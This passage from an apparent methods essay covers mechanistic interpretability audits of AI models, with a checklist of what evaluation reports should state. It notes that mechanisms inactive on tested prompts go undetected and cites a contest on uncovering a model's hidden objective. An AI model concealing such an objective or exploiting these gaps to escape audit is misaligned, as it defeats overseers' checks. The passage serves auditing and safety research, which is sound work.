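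A mechanistic test may also fail to establish that a mechanism is absent, because interventions too use a finite set of prompts, and a mechanism that stays inactive on all of them will have no effect to measure. Seth and Sankarapu say that mechanistic interpretability isn't mature enough to close the gap. They cite a blind contest in which teams with interpretability tools were better at uncovering a hidden objective than a team without access to the training data. The result is encouraging, but the losing team's lack of data makes it hard to tell how much the tools contributed. Seth and Sankarapu propose adding probes, activation patching and comparisons before and after training to the voluntary access that some developers already give outside testers.

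Barez and colleagues question many researchers' more basic assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer. That assumption is largely untested. For each safety task, they ask whether a method that ignores the model's internals would do just as well.

These positions conflict less than their titles suggest, because they concern different claims. An evaluator should test a claim that a model answers correctly on a stated range of inputs by checking its answers on that range. A claim about why the model answers correctly needs a causal intervention. Both kinds of evidence can support a claim that a model will never do something, but neither can currently guarantee it.

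### What a report must state

A reader can judge a mechanistic evaluation only if its report includes the following:

- The exact version of the model, and the software used for the interventions if it differs from what the model normally runs on.
- The intended mechanism, the rival mechanisms considered, and the result that would have counted against the claim. The report should say which of these the evaluator wrote down before seeing any results.
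- The range of inputs that the claim covers, how the evaluator made the pairs, and how many pairs they dropped because the model answered wrongly.
- Every site searched, whether the replacement came before or after the layer's computation, and what the replacement values were.
- Accuracy on the same inputs, alongside the original, corrupted and restored scores.
- The number of independent inputs, an interval for each main score, and the spread across inputs and training runs.
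- Results for the controls, including reference models with and without the mechanism, and for learned maps an untrained copy of the model.
- Which effects come from real interventions and which from gradient estimates, with a measure of how well the two agree in this model.
- The assumptions that connect the score to the causal claim, and what would change if one of them failed.
- At least one prediction about new inputs, made before testing them, and whether it came true.
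- Anything the evaluator left out for lack of access, time or computing power.
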